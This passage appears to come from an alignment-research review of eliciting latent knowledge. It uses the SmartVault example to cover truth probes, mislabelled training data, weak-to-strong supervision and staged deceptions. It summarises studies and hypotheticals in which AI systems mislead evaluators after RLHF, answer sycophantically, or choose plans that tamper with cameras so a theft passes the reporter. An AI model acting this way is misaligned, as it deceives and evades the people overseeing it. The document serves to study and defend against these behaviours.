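where *G* is the set of maths scores and *X* is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. If a method scores the two kinds of question in exactly the same way, the result is 50 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent if the political scores all cluster around the average maths score.

Every easy-to-hard and label-free method scored below 60 per cent, even though some separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Their confidence scores were about as high on questions of political value as on arithmetic. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that probes should allow for statements that are neither true nor false. It adds that a middling score may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot read what the model has represented.

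These two challenges do not involve a human simulator. The malicious commands were not designed to deceive the person who supplied the labels, and a person can recognise a political opinion as easily as a model can. But the challenges still matter for the baseline, because a reporter that answers confidently when the predictor has no answer would mislead the SmartVault's owner even if it had no tendency to imitate people.

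### How far the two hopes helped

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more robust. First, they combined label-free and easy-to-hard training by having the probe minimise both the CCS loss on the hard examples and a supervised loss on the easy ones, hoping that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. Second, they built an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, each reading a different direction in the model's activations, because even if the most salient direction is the wrong one, one of the others may be right.

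They set the weights in an ensemble in two ways. In the first, each probe counts positively if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. In the second, a probe's weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), where AUROC is its score on the easy labelled examples. A probe that scores 0.9 then counts about twenty times as much as one that scores 0.6.

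The new methods sometimes did better than the old ones, but none was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked factual correctness on the political statements. But on the mixture of maths and politics, one such ensemble, weighted by its results on easy examples, was poor at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembling helps with some irrelevant features but does not solve the problem. They did not test fine-tuning, and they describe some of their datasets as unrealistic.

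Weighting by easy examples can discount a feature such as political leaning, which would predict the easy labels badly, but not human belief, which predicts them as well as the truth does. Taking a consensus of the probes doesn't help either if most of them follow what people believe.

### When a person in the conversation is wrong

Some experiments put a false human belief in front of the model and test whether a truth probe still works. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first trained probes on five kinds of statement, including empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. The researchers then asked a model science and maths questions, and repeated them with a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a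 sycophantic lie.

The probes scored only about 0.55 on such lies. A probe trained on all the kinds of data, including labelled examples of sycophancy, performed well, so the activations did contain the relevant information. Training the model as a chat assistant seems to have made that information harder to extract. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

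*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes the idea that a model handles sycophancy and ordinary lying by separate mechanisms. It argues that trained probes pick up details specific to their task, which hide a signal common to sycophancy and lying, and that difference-in-means probes isolate that signal. Mallen and colleagues also found that difference-in-means probes performed better than standard linear classifiers when questions became harder. If this explanation is right, some of the poor transfer comes from the choice of probe, and a better probe might fix that part without new data.

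A simulator, meaning a probe that scored statements by whether people believe them, could have fitted the factual training data in this test. We can't tell from the results whether any probe did so. A score near 0.5 means that the probe did not separate sycophantic answers from honest ones, which could happen for many reasons. It is possible for a probe to find human beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), simple probes on two 7-billion-parameter models could identify both what a character in a story believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe.

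Beliefs shared by a whole society would match the labeller's errors more closely than one user's opinion would. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested falsehoods that people once accepted in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five typical characters from past eras. For each character, they compared false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

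The probe's scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play a character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method of character training raised them by 0.124, although the model now stood by these beliefs 62 per cent of the time when challenged. Role-play still had some effect, because falsehoods a character would have believed scored consistently higher than matched falsehoods the character would have rejected.

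After the simpler fine-tuning, the character's false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale. That training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must already have scored well above the average falsehood. This might be because people once accepted them as true, but it might also be because of their wording or subject.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes may read the model's own judgement of what is true, which can be mistaken. That would not be a failure in a reporter, because eliciting latent knowledge only requires reporting what the model knows. But Sturgeon and colleagues both trained and graded their probe using labels based on present-day knowledge. A probe that read what educated people believe today would classify Darwin's aether as false just as confidently as one that read the model's own view. Telling the two apart would require test statements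 that the labellers themselves get wrong, with correct answers from another source.

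## Wrong labels and how to remove them

The baseline uses only questions whose answers people are sure of, but people are sometimes wrong even then. A confident error is a wrong label from someone who was sure it was right.

Suppose the designers collect 10,000 labels and the labellers make one confident error in every 2,000. In five cases, a thief has left a fake good enough to fool the labeller, who writes that the diamond is still on its pedestal. The direct translator answers "no" in all five, and training penalizes it for being right. The human simulator answers "yes" because it reaches the same conclusion as the labeller.

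| Labels | Direct translator's errors | Human simulator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 correct labels | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but with 5 random slips | 5 | 5 |
| The same, but with 5 confident errors | 5 | 0 |

The middle row shows why noise does less harm. If the labeller understood the five cases but pressed the wrong key, neither reporter could predict the slips. Both reporters' answers would fail to match the labels in those five cases, so the slips would not make training favour either reporter.

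The 9,995 correct labels fit both reporters, so only the five wrong ones, 0.05 per cent of the total, favour one over the other. Suppose each reporter predicts its own answer with probability 0.999. By Bayes' rule, each confident error then multiplies the odds in the simulator's favour by 0.999/0.001 = 999, and five of them multiply the odds by about 10¹⁵. Counted in bits, as in Christiano's earlier example, the translator would have to be about 50 bits simpler than the simulator for the two to be equally probable. Collecting more labels at the same error rate makes the problem worse, because 100,000 labels would contain 50 confident errors and the translator would need an advantage of about 500 bits.

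### The strawberry and the button

This worry is older than the Alignment Research Center's report. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person puts objects in front of the AI's webcam, and a second person, User2, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Her button presses are the labels. Each press ends a chain of causes: a farm grows a strawberry, someone puts it on the pedestal, User2 sees and recognises it, and her finger presses the button. The designers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but "things User2 takes for strawberries" and "whatever makes the button go down" also fit the labels.

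Yudkowsky argues that concepts from later in the chain will fit the labels better. Real strawberries cause button presses, so a model of the button already includes the effect of strawberries, but a model of strawberries misses anything that goes wrong afterwards. In his example, User2 slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither the properties of strawberries nor User2's beliefs explain this label, but a model that includes banana peels on the floor could predict it. Even random slips may therefore favour a simulator, if it models the whole labelling process and can observe something that predicts them.

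The problem may also appear late. An AI that understands strawberries but not psychology has no better explanation of the labels than strawberries, and may switch to a better one when it learns how User2 thinks. Letting the AI run experiments to find out what the designers meant would not help. If it made a convincing plastic strawberry, User2 would press the button, which would support the wrong concept. The designers could forbid the AI to use its model of User2, but Yudkowsky suspects that the AI might still represent the same model as some very complicated property of the object on the pedestal.

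He did not think the problem was hopeless for machine learning. He suggests, for example, letting the AI learn the strawberry category well and then preventing the concept from becoming more complex. He is pessimistic about the limit of advanced intelligence, where he says the best possible classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2". Christiano and colleagues point out that "best possible" could mean the most natural model, or the one that would predict best if the designers extended the data, rather than the one that best fits the training data. On either of those readings, correcting every label would not remove the worry, and the outcome would again depend on inductive bias.

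### The margin of error

Christiano and colleagues discuss wrong labels mostly in an appendix. They thought there were many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, and that inductive bias was more likely to be a fundamental obstacle. Even if the labels had no errors, the two reporters would fit them equally well.

They also argue that nobody can know how clean the labels must be until there is a training method that favours the translator. A method that favours it when the labels are perfect should still favour it when a small enough number are wrong. They call this tolerance the "margin of error". A method that doesn't favour the translator has no margin. In the calculation above, a method that gave the translator a 50-bit advantage would have a margin of about five confident errors. With a 5,000-bit advantage, the margin would be about 500, and an error rate of one in 2,000 would hardly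 matter.

A new method might also need different data. Christiano and colleagues add that until designers know how they will train the reporter, they may not know what would count as perfect data.

### Four remedies

Christiano and colleagues suggest four ways to deal with errors. One is to change what counts as a mistake. If training rewards the reporter for reproducing a labeller's exact answer, then every arbitrary choice of wording helps the simulator. A translator that says "the robber has the diamond" would lose to a simulator that predicts the labeller's actual words, "the diamond is gone", although both answers are true. Instead, the designers can generate an alternative answer *A*′ to compare with each answer *A*, and use the loss

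loss(*A*) = 1 if *A* is unambiguously worse than *A*′, and 0 otherwise.

An honest answer should then almost never incur a loss, however the labeller would have phrased it. The rule is harder to apply to probabilities. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10 per cent chance of staying in the room and it stayed, that answer is not unambiguously worse than 90 per cent, because unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues do not consider this a fundamental obstacle, because the predictor can generate many specific courses of events and the reporter can answer questions about each one. Counting those answers gives the probabilities.

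But the rule does little about confident errors. A labeller fooled by a fake diamond will judge "no, it's gone" unambiguously worse than "yes, it's there", so training still penalizes the translator for the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues' claim that an honest answer will never lose such a comparison depends on the dataset already being close to perfect.

Another remedy aims to make labellers admit they are unsure where they would otherwise be confidently wrong. The designers train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be wrong, for instance that a fake would look the same from this angle. The labeller can then decline to judge, and the designers drop the case from the data. This can happen often, as long as there are enough cases where people are still sure after hearing the objections. Christiano and colleagues have in mind error rates as low as one in a billion, which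 they think people could reach with enough care. They expect the critic's task to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict what will happen and what people will think about it.

But a sophisticated AI might be able to make a person doubt anything, and a critic that did not point out a well-hidden theft would leave the error in place. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the first danger and rely on other methods to guard against it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, or iterated amplification, which uses AI assistants already judged trustworthy to help supervise the next ones. The remedy therefore depends on progress in another part of alignment research.

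The designers could also train the reporter on fewer examples. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no errors among them. At a rate of one confident error in 2,000 labels, the chance that 10,000 labels contain none is (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 0.7 per cent. For 200 labels, the chance is about 90 per cent.

Some ways of learning faster, such as reusing parts of the predictor (including its model of people), also help the simulator. Christiano and colleagues expect the translator to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is complex compared with the predictor. In their example with a billion labels, they would want an error rate of about one in a billion. Even at that rate, the designers would have only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding every error.

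Checking a billion labels with extreme care would be expensive, so the last remedy is to find the few that matter. Suppose the designers have some situations in which the translator and the simulator would disagree, even if they don't know the right answers. If a handful of training examples determines which reporter they get, those examples will have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in these situations. Influence functions use the gradient of the loss to estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a given training example had more or less weight. The designers can use these estimates to find the influential labels, then recheck or discard them.

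This works best when training already favours the translator and only a few errors push the other way. If thousands of labels contain the same mistake, each one may have little influence. If training favours the simulator, the surprising examples may be the correctly labelled ones that contradict it. Discarding them would remove the evidence the designers need, and rechecking them would save them only if the checker could discover the truth.

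### How far strong models copy a weak supervisor

The calculation with five errors assumes that the simulator can predict the labellers' mistakes and that training will find the simulator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment from OpenAI, tested what happens when a strong model learns from labels containing many mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained a small language model on a task, then fine-tuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on the small model's answers. The small model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. If the larger model, the student, copied its supervisor perfectly, it would do no better than the supervisor. They measured how much of the gap the student closed between its supervisor's accuracy and that of the same large model trained on correct labels.

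Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of it.

The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, and many students agreed noticeably more often than that. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that peak required checking the student against the correct answers.

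Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, typical recovery on language tasks rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspect that this is because their students were bad at predicting a smaller model's errors. A future system that has learned a great deal about people may predict human errors much more easily, and so copy more of them.

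They therefore made imitation easy. They added a sentence to every question giving the writer's opinion on whether the answer is correct, and this opinion always matched the supervisor's label. A student could fit the labels perfectly by repeating it. The table gives the average share of the gap that students recovered.

| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the confidence term |
|---|---|---|
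| Original | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| With the supervisor's label stated | 0.002 | 0.046 |

Nearly all the improvement disappeared, though the confidence term still helped on a few tasks. In a smaller experiment on science questions, the researchers kept the error rate the same and changed only how predictable the errors were. Students did little better than a supervisor whose judgements they could reproduce exactly from their own features. When the researchers flipped labels at random instead, the students were much more accurate than the labels.

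These results suggest that the margin for error can be very large. The supervisors made far more than one mistake in 2,000, and many students still learned mostly the right task. But the margin almost vanished when the supervisors' answers became trivial to copy, so designers cannot judge from an error rate alone whether their labels are good enough. A reporter attached to a predictor with a detailed model of people might easily reproduce their mistakes, though perhaps not as easily as if it could read the answer in the question. Burns and colleagues also caution that their models had read a great deal of correct human writing on similar tasks. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to elicit.

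### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Designers with a fixed budget can buy many cheap, doubtful labels or fewer careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. The cheap labels came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the careful ones were the correct answers from the benchmarks. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cheap labels first and then on the careful ones. They set notional prices of $1 for a careful label and $0.10 for a cheap one. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks.

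| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of cheap labels in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, cheap labels help more than careful ones because the budget buys enough of them to teach the model roughly what the task is. Eventually, adding more cheap labels stops helping, and careful labels become worth buying. With a large enough budget, it is best to buy only careful labels. Adding two example questions with cheap labels to the prompt also often improved accuracy, by up to 5 percentage points for the same budget.

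This experiment offers some support for the idea of learning from fewer examples. On the MMLU benchmark, neither 256 nor 1,024 careful labels reliably elicited the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but both amounts elicited most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, since OpenAI's model may differ from the others in more than size. If larger models do need so few labels, designers could check each one very carefully.

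They also tried using the model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label carefully. After training on the cheap labels, they picked the examples on which the model's prediction was closest to 50 per cent. At a budget of $257 this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent, and at larger budgets it made no difference. The method would probably not find many confident errors, because a model that has learned the labellers' mistake will be confident about it too.

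In these experiments, paying for a label always produced a correct one. But if a theft from the SmartVault leaves no trace that the labellers can see, the designers could spend more time on each case and would only make the labellers more confident in the wrong answer.

### When training makes people worse judges

The calculations so far treat the labellers' error rate as fixed, but it may rise if a model learns to produce things that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to get high ratings from people or from a reward model that imitates them. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge whether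 each answer was correct, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

Evaluators approved more of the models' work after RLHF, though the work was hardly any more correct. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for two versions of the question-answering task, and by 14.3 points for programming. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong overall, and how often they accepted a wrong answer on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

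| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that an evaluator thought to write. The evaluators had not become careless, since they still used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than they had before the training.

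Evaluators were confident in some of their new mistakes. On the question-answering task, they more often said they were 100 per cent sure of an answer that was wrong. On programming, the increase was mostly in errors made with 75 per cent confidence. Wen and colleagues advise caution about these figures because their payment scheme discouraged evaluators from saying they were unsure. If the pattern is real, dropping the cases evaluators are unsure about would leave many of the new errors in the data.

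Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF caused these results. They inspected the code and found that the question-answering model usually received only the beginning of each passage. They estimate that about 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. Training like this rewards persuasive answers and gives the model little chance to learn to give correct ones.

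Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, but this time they gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent. They then removed the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. The other changes were enough to stop that pattern, which undercuts their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible and shows that the original result was fragile.

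Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming models. About 30 per cent of the programming problems were also too long for the model's input limit, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They point out that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and say they withheld the passage because real evaluators often have no time to check a long source.

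The critique weakens the claim that standard training commonly produces misleading models, but the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from these models than before. Their error rates are not an estimate for the baseline, where people label only easy cases and can take their time. The rates do show that a figure such as one error in 2,000 depends on the cases as well as on the people labelling them. If the SmartVault's designers measured it on a weak AI's plans, it could be far too low for the plans of a stronger AI, whose search keeps whatever footage people find most convincing.

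## Staging deceptions and letting the person who staged them write the labels

Correcting every label would still not give the designers examples that distinguish a reporter that imitates human judgement from one that doesn't. They need cases where the footage would fool a person but the label is correct. Whoever writes such a label must know something the footage doesn't show, and the obvious candidate is the person who staged the deception.

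Christiano and colleagues used staged deceptions in their first attempt to build a dataset that separates what is correct from what looks correct to a human. A trusted person, the operator, controls the SmartVault's actuators and tries to fool a second person, the observer, who sees the footage and the list of actions. The operator then answers the training questions. Suppose the operator hacks the camera to keep showing an old picture, then opens the vault for an accomplice, who takes the diamond. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the observer will probably say "yes", but the operator knows that it is gone and writes "no".

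The owner built an AI because the actuators were too complicated for people to use, but a human operator may still be able to stage a deception, because that takes only one plan that works. Guarding the diamond is harder because it means coping with whatever a thief might try.

### A hundred ways to hack a camera

In the report's model, the operator and the observer know the same things and reason with the same Bayes net. The operator's advantage comes from choosing the plan. The operator watches the earlier footage, looks for a way to produce the desired effect, and picks actions to carry it out. By the end, the operator is unusually sure about the few facts the plan depends on, while the observer has to guess which facts matter.

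Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a camera that has 100 software vulnerabilities, any of which a person could think of when looking for one. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that the operator's actions exploit any of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera.

To put this in symbols, let *x*_k be 1 if the actions exploit vulnerability *k*, and 0 if they don't. Whether anyone has hacked the camera is then

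*T* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*₁₀₀),

which is 1 if the actions exploit at least one vulnerability. The operator knows that *x*₉ = 1, so *T* = 1. The observer works out only max(*x*₁₂, *x*₁₇, *x*₉₀), which is 0, and takes that as the answer.

The report gives no figures for how much this would count against a human simulator, but a made-up example shows the scale. Suppose operators stage 1,000 attacks, ten for each of 100 vulnerabilities, and the observer checks three vulnerabilities at random each time. The observer will check the right one about 3 per cent of the time and miss about 970 attacks. A simulator of this observer would therefore make about 970 errors, while a direct translator would make none, provided the predictor recognised every attack.

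In the earlier calculation with confident errors, each wrong answer multiplied the odds against a reporter by 999, which is about 10 bits. At that rate, 970 errors would count about 9,700 bits against the simulator, slightly outweighing the 9,000-bit advantage that Christiano gave it in his illustration. If the observer had labelled the same attacks, the 9,700 bits would have counted in the simulator's favour.

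The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another deception that an operator could stage, although it does so to discuss a different strategy. A thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second in the first attempt, half a second in the second, and so on. In the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the footage never shows it moving. A simulator of someone watching the footage would report the theft in the first nine attempts, then abruptly switch to reporting that the diamond is safe, although the theft has hardly changed. An operator who staged all ten attempts would label them all "no", which would make the tenth a separating example.

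### A simulator that checks every possibility

The operator's plan is still something the observer could understand. If the operator explained vulnerability 9, the observer would see how the attack worked. The breaker can therefore describe a reporter that simulates a more thorough person than the observer. It is a stronger simulator, meaning one that imitates an improved labelling process instead of an ordinary observer, and it works as follows:

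1. It takes the same inputs as the ordinary simulator.
2. It checks for signs of all 100 vulnerabilities, where the observer would check three.
3. When it reaches number 9, it finds that the actions exploit it, and answers that the diamond has gone.
4. After training, the AI running the vault uses an attack that is not among the 100. Every check comes up empty, and the stronger simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

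The table continues the made-up example, with another 1,000 attacks of a kind that no human understands. The predictor recognises all the attacks.

| Cases | Direct translator's errors | Ordinary simulator's errors | Stronger simulator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 obvious cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 staged attacks | 0 | about 970 | 0 |
| 1,000 attacks that no human understands | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

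Only the obvious cases and the staged attacks can appear in the training data with correct labels, and the stronger simulator does as well as the translator on those. The stronger simulator also need not be much more complicated than the ordinary one, because it contains the same model of what people know, and an instruction to check everything is hardly longer than one to check a few things. The 9,700 bits of evidence do not count against it, so it could keep most of the 9,000-bit advantage.

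Christiano and colleagues suggest an attack that no human understands, in which the AI uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous to a person. The human's net doesn't contain the physical principles behind the attack, so a person might see every command in the list and still have no reason to connect them with the camera. The predictor understands the connection because it needs it to forecast the footage. A direct translator would therefore report the theft, which even perfect reasoning with human concepts would not reveal.

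No operator can stage this attack. A labeller would need help from an AI or more information, such as readings from the extra sensors that the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers.

A reporter that learns to simulate the operator, who in training always knew about the tampering, may still fail to report the transistor attack. A human operator who carried out that attack would probably have hit on it by accident, so the reporter would be simulating someone as surprised as the observer. Christiano and colleagues admit that such an accident is too unlikely to be the best explanation of the actions, but they think the reporter might still generalise this way because it would never have met anything so improbable in training. The best explanation might also be something worse, for instance that a more intelligent AI has killed the operator and is making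 the decisions. The reporter would then predict that AI's answers instead of a person's.

Friedl and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem rules out only certainty, so staged attacks might still make an honest reporter more likely.

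### Attacks that the predictor finds and a simulator might miss

Checking 100 vulnerabilities is easy, but real plans can combine many ideas. Ten steps with 100 options each give 10²⁰ possible plans, too many for any simulator to check one at a time. Christiano and colleagues accept that perfect inference is infeasible. Their bad reporter makes the best inference it can in the human's net, so it may miss some of the staged attacks. The counterexample works only if the translator would also get wrong every attack that this reporter misses.

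They base this claim on what the predictor must have identified. Suppose the operator hacks the camera through vulnerability 9 and the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal. If the predictor had foreseen the theft but missed the vulnerability, it would have forecast an empty pedestal, so it must have identified the vulnerability. A reporter that reasons as well as it can with human concepts should be able to identify the vulnerability too, since people understand it.

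The first step does not hold if the predictor overlooked both the hack and the theft, because it would still forecast normal footage. A translator would then have no knowledge of the theft to report, so both reporters would say that the diamond is safe, and the operator's label would count against both. Christiano and colleagues recognise that an operator will sometimes fool the AI as well as the observer.

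The second step is less certain, because the predictor may have found the vulnerability by using far more computation than the reporter has, or in a way that has no counterpart in human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their short version of the argument leaves out important subtleties. The table shows what an operator's correct label does in each case.

| Does the predictor recognise the attack? | Does the stronger simulator find it? | Reporter that the label favours |
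|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| No | No | Neither |
| Yes | No | Direct translator |
| No | Yes | Stronger simulator |

A dataset with many attacks that the predictor recognises and the simulator misses would defeat the counterexample. But if an operator used a familiar human trick that the predictor overlooked, a simulator that checked for it would be right and the translator would be wrong.

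Encrypted text seems at first to provide the attacks the designers want. Christiano and colleagues point out that an operator could write and encrypt some text, and that an identical person watching would take exponentially long to work out what it said. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search. With a 128-bit key, a computer testing a trillion values a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. An observer who spots one step of an ordinary plan can often guess the next, but with a good cipher a nearly correct key is no more help than a completely wrong one.

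However, the operator has the same advantage over the predictor. The predictor did not choose the message and has only the actions and the earlier footage as input, so it cannot read the message either, and a translator would have nothing to report. Christiano and colleagues note that both reporters could fail in a case like this.

A useful case would have to be hard enough to defeat the simulator but easy enough for the predictor. Suppose the predictor can test 10¹⁵ keys while making a forecast, and the reporter, which has to be cheap to run, can test 10¹². The designers choose a 45-bit key, which has about 3.5 × 10¹³ possible values. The operator uses it to send one of three encrypted orders to a device in the vault:

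- do nothing;
- take the diamond in full view of the camera;
- freeze the camera's picture, then take the diamond.

The predictor has to decrypt the order to forecast whether the pedestal will look empty. If it forecasts a diamond on the pedestal, the simulator usually can't determine whether the device has done nothing or has frozen the picture. The translator can, because it only has to read the order that the predictor has already decrypted.

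This example is artificial, and a predictor would learn to break the cipher only if doing so improved its forecasts enough. But it shows what harder data might achieve. Christiano and colleagues consider combining such data with a penalty on the reporter's computation, which could favour a translator that reuses the predictor's work over a simulator that has to reason from scratch. They have no such dataset but could not rule one out, and they found this possibility much more hopeful than the strategies they had considered earlier.

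The designers would also have to make sure that no simpler change to the simulator worked equally well. In the example, a reporter could copy the decrypted order from the predictor and then simulate a person who had read it. This reporter would fit all the operator's labels but still miss the transistor attack.

### What staged attacks can still do

Staged attacks make it harder for the SmartVault's AI to get a bad plan past the reporter. If the reporter simulates a hurried observer, the AI can exploit almost any of the 100 vulnerabilities. If the reporter checks all 100, the AI needs an attack that people would not understand. A fairly weak AI might never find one, in which case a stronger simulator would protect the diamond as well as a translator would. With a more capable AI, searching for plans becomes dangerous, because the owner will reject every bad plan the reporter catches and leave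 only the ones it misses.

Staging also lets people answer correctly in a wider range of cases. A camera designer could stage attacks on the camera, and a locksmith could stage attacks on the door. Christiano and colleagues suggest using many labellers in this way when people know different things, with each labelling the cases they understand. The concern is then a simulator that combines what all of them know.

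To test whether the reporter had learned more than a list of tricks, the designers could train it on attacks that use 60 of the vulnerabilities and test it on the other 40. A reporter that had only memorised the signs of the first 60 would do badly. A translator would do well, but so would a simulator that reasoned about all 100, so a good result would not distinguish between them.

Operators can make confident errors too. An operator who writes the label from the plan alone will be wrong whenever the plan fails unnoticed, and a simulator of the operator could copy the mistake. These errors should be easier to prevent than an observer's, because the operator can go into the vault afterwards and look at the pedestal.

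Christiano and colleagues would use similar data if someone gave them a powerful AI and little time to prepare. They would look for cases that are as hard as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They had no good recipe for producing such cases and would rely on highly skilled people to invent them. They would train some reporters on these cases and others on more cautiously chosen data, then treat a plan as suspect if any reporter warned of tampering. Where possible, they would also keep some of the reporters' training data from the predictor, so that it could not reliably infer how much the human evaluators could detect. They thought these cases, combined with AI help for the labellers, might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

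## Giving the labellers information that the ordinary observer lacks

An operator can stage only thefts that people know how to carry out, but labellers can also learn the truth from evidence outside the ordinary footage, such as another camera or a visit to the vault. They can then label some thefts that nobody understands, because a labeller who finds the pedestal empty can write "no" without knowing how the theft was done.

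### A hidden second camera

Suppose the designers hide a second camera in the vault. The ordinary observer still sees only the first camera's footage, but the labellers see footage from both. The table shows the number of errors each reporter makes, measured against the truth.

| Cases | Direct translator | Simulator of someone who sees the first camera | Simulator of someone who sees both cameras |
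|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 obvious cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 thefts that fool only the first camera | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 thefts that fool both cameras | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The labellers label the thefts in the second row correctly, so those thefts are separating examples for the ordinary simulator. At the earlier rate of about 10 bits for each wrong answer, they count nearly 10,000 bits against it, but nothing against the stronger simulator, which predicts what someone who saw both cameras would say. If any thefts from the third row enter the training data, the labellers will mark the diamond as safe, and those labels will favour the stronger simulator over the translator.

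The stronger simulator has to determine what the hidden camera will show. If the predictor also forecasts that footage, the reporter can copy the forecast. If the designers withhold the footage from the predictor, the reporter has to work out the hidden camera's view from the predictor's internal state. This requires finding the pedestal and whatever is on it, which takes part of the same dictionary that a translator needs. Withholding the footage therefore makes the stronger simulator more complicated, but the simulator still fits every label.

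Adding cameras reduces the number of thefts that fool them all, but the AI's search can still find those that remain. Suppose a bad plan has a one in ten chance of fooling any given camera, independently of the others. One bad plan in 100,000 would then fool all five of a set of five cameras. A search through ten million bad plans would find about 100 of these, and a reporter that simulates someone watching all five cameras would approve them.

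### Inspections, experts and withheld data

Other sources of information penalize different simulators. The table gives the stronger simulator that each one leaves in place.

| Source of the labels | Simulator it penalizes | Simulator that survives | Thefts the survivor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors | Someone who sees the ordinary footage | Someone who sees every sensor | Those that fool every sensor |
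| Later inspection | Someone who relies on the sensors | The inspector | Those that leave a fake good enough to pass inspection |
| Expert review | An ordinary observer | An expert with the same evidence | Those that rely on facts no expert knows |
| Data withheld from the predictor | An evaluator with known abilities | A range of possible evaluators | Those that almost no evaluator would notice |

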